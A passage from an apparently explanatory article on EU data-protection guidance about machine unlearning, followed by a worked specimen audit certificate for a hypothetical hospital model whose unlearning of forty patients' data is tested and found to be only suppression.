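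The other set covers data that developers scrape from websites. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) warn that a model may memorise and reproduce personal data, and they recommend measures against memorisation and attacks. A summary by the law firm Revera, *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, mentions unlearning in connection with the safeguards for sensitive data such as health records. But according to National Law Review's commentary *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the board also acknowledges that a model cannot yet easily unlearn data. Unlearning alone will probably not satisfy a regulator. The guidelines may still change, because the EDPB is accepting comments until 30 October 2026.

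Under the 2024 opinion, the developer supplies evidence and the national regulator judges it. Inspectors and governments divided the work similarly under the INF Treaty. An auditor would be wise to keep to the inspector's role and leave any statement about legal compliance off the certificate.

### A specimen certificate

Suppose a hospital has an internal model, WardNote-3B, that answers staff questions about patients. Forty patients ask to be removed from it. The hospital plans to retrain the model without their letters by the end of March 2027. In the meantime, it uses an unlearning method and hires an auditor.

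She asks 800 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the unlearned model gets 26% right, compared with 25% for guessing. This doesn't quite prove that the model reveals nothing. If it gave the right answer to a share k of the questions from memory and guessed the rest, its expected score would be

k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

With 800 questions, a score of 26% is compatible with a true score of up to about 28.6%, at 95% confidence. Setting the formula equal to 28.6% gives a k of about 5%, so the model might still reveal up to one fact in twenty. The auditor puts this 5% on the certificate.

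| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | WardNote-3B, version 4.2. Annex A gives the hash of the weights. |
| Scope | Facts from the letters of 40 patients, whom Annex B lists by code number. |
| Claim | In the question tests below, the model answered about as accurately as a control that never saw these letters. |
| Not claimed | That the letters no longer influence the model, that the model is anonymous, or that the hospital has met its legal duties. |
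| Control | The same base model, trained on letters from another hospital. |
| Direct questions | 800 questions, 20 per patient. Before unlearning: 70%. After: 26%. Control: 27%. Up to about 5% of the facts may remain available by this route. |
| Worst single patient | 9 of 20 correct. Control: 10 of 20. |
| Rephrased questions | 12 wordings in two languages. Highest score for any wording: 28%. Control: 28%. |
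| Relearning test | The auditor retrained both models on facts about 20 patients and asked 400 questions about the other 20. Unlearned model: 58%. Control: 30%. |
| Finding | Suppression. Knowledge of the patients remains in the weights. |
| Not tested | Letters or notes in the prompt, deliberately altered inputs, and other languages. |
| Retained items | One encrypted copy of the original checkpoint, which the hospital and auditor can open only together; the patients' letters, in their medical records; the test questions and answers. |
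| Access | Hospital staff, through the ward question service only. No fine-tuning and no downloads. |
| Retesting | Every three months, and after publication of any relevant new attack. |
| Void if | Anyone changes the weights, copies them off the hospital's server, restores the original checkpoint or opens the service to outside users, or if anyone obtains a listed patient's data through the service. |
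| Valid | 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2027. |
| Signatures | The hospital signs for the retained items and access. The auditor signs for the tests and the finding. |
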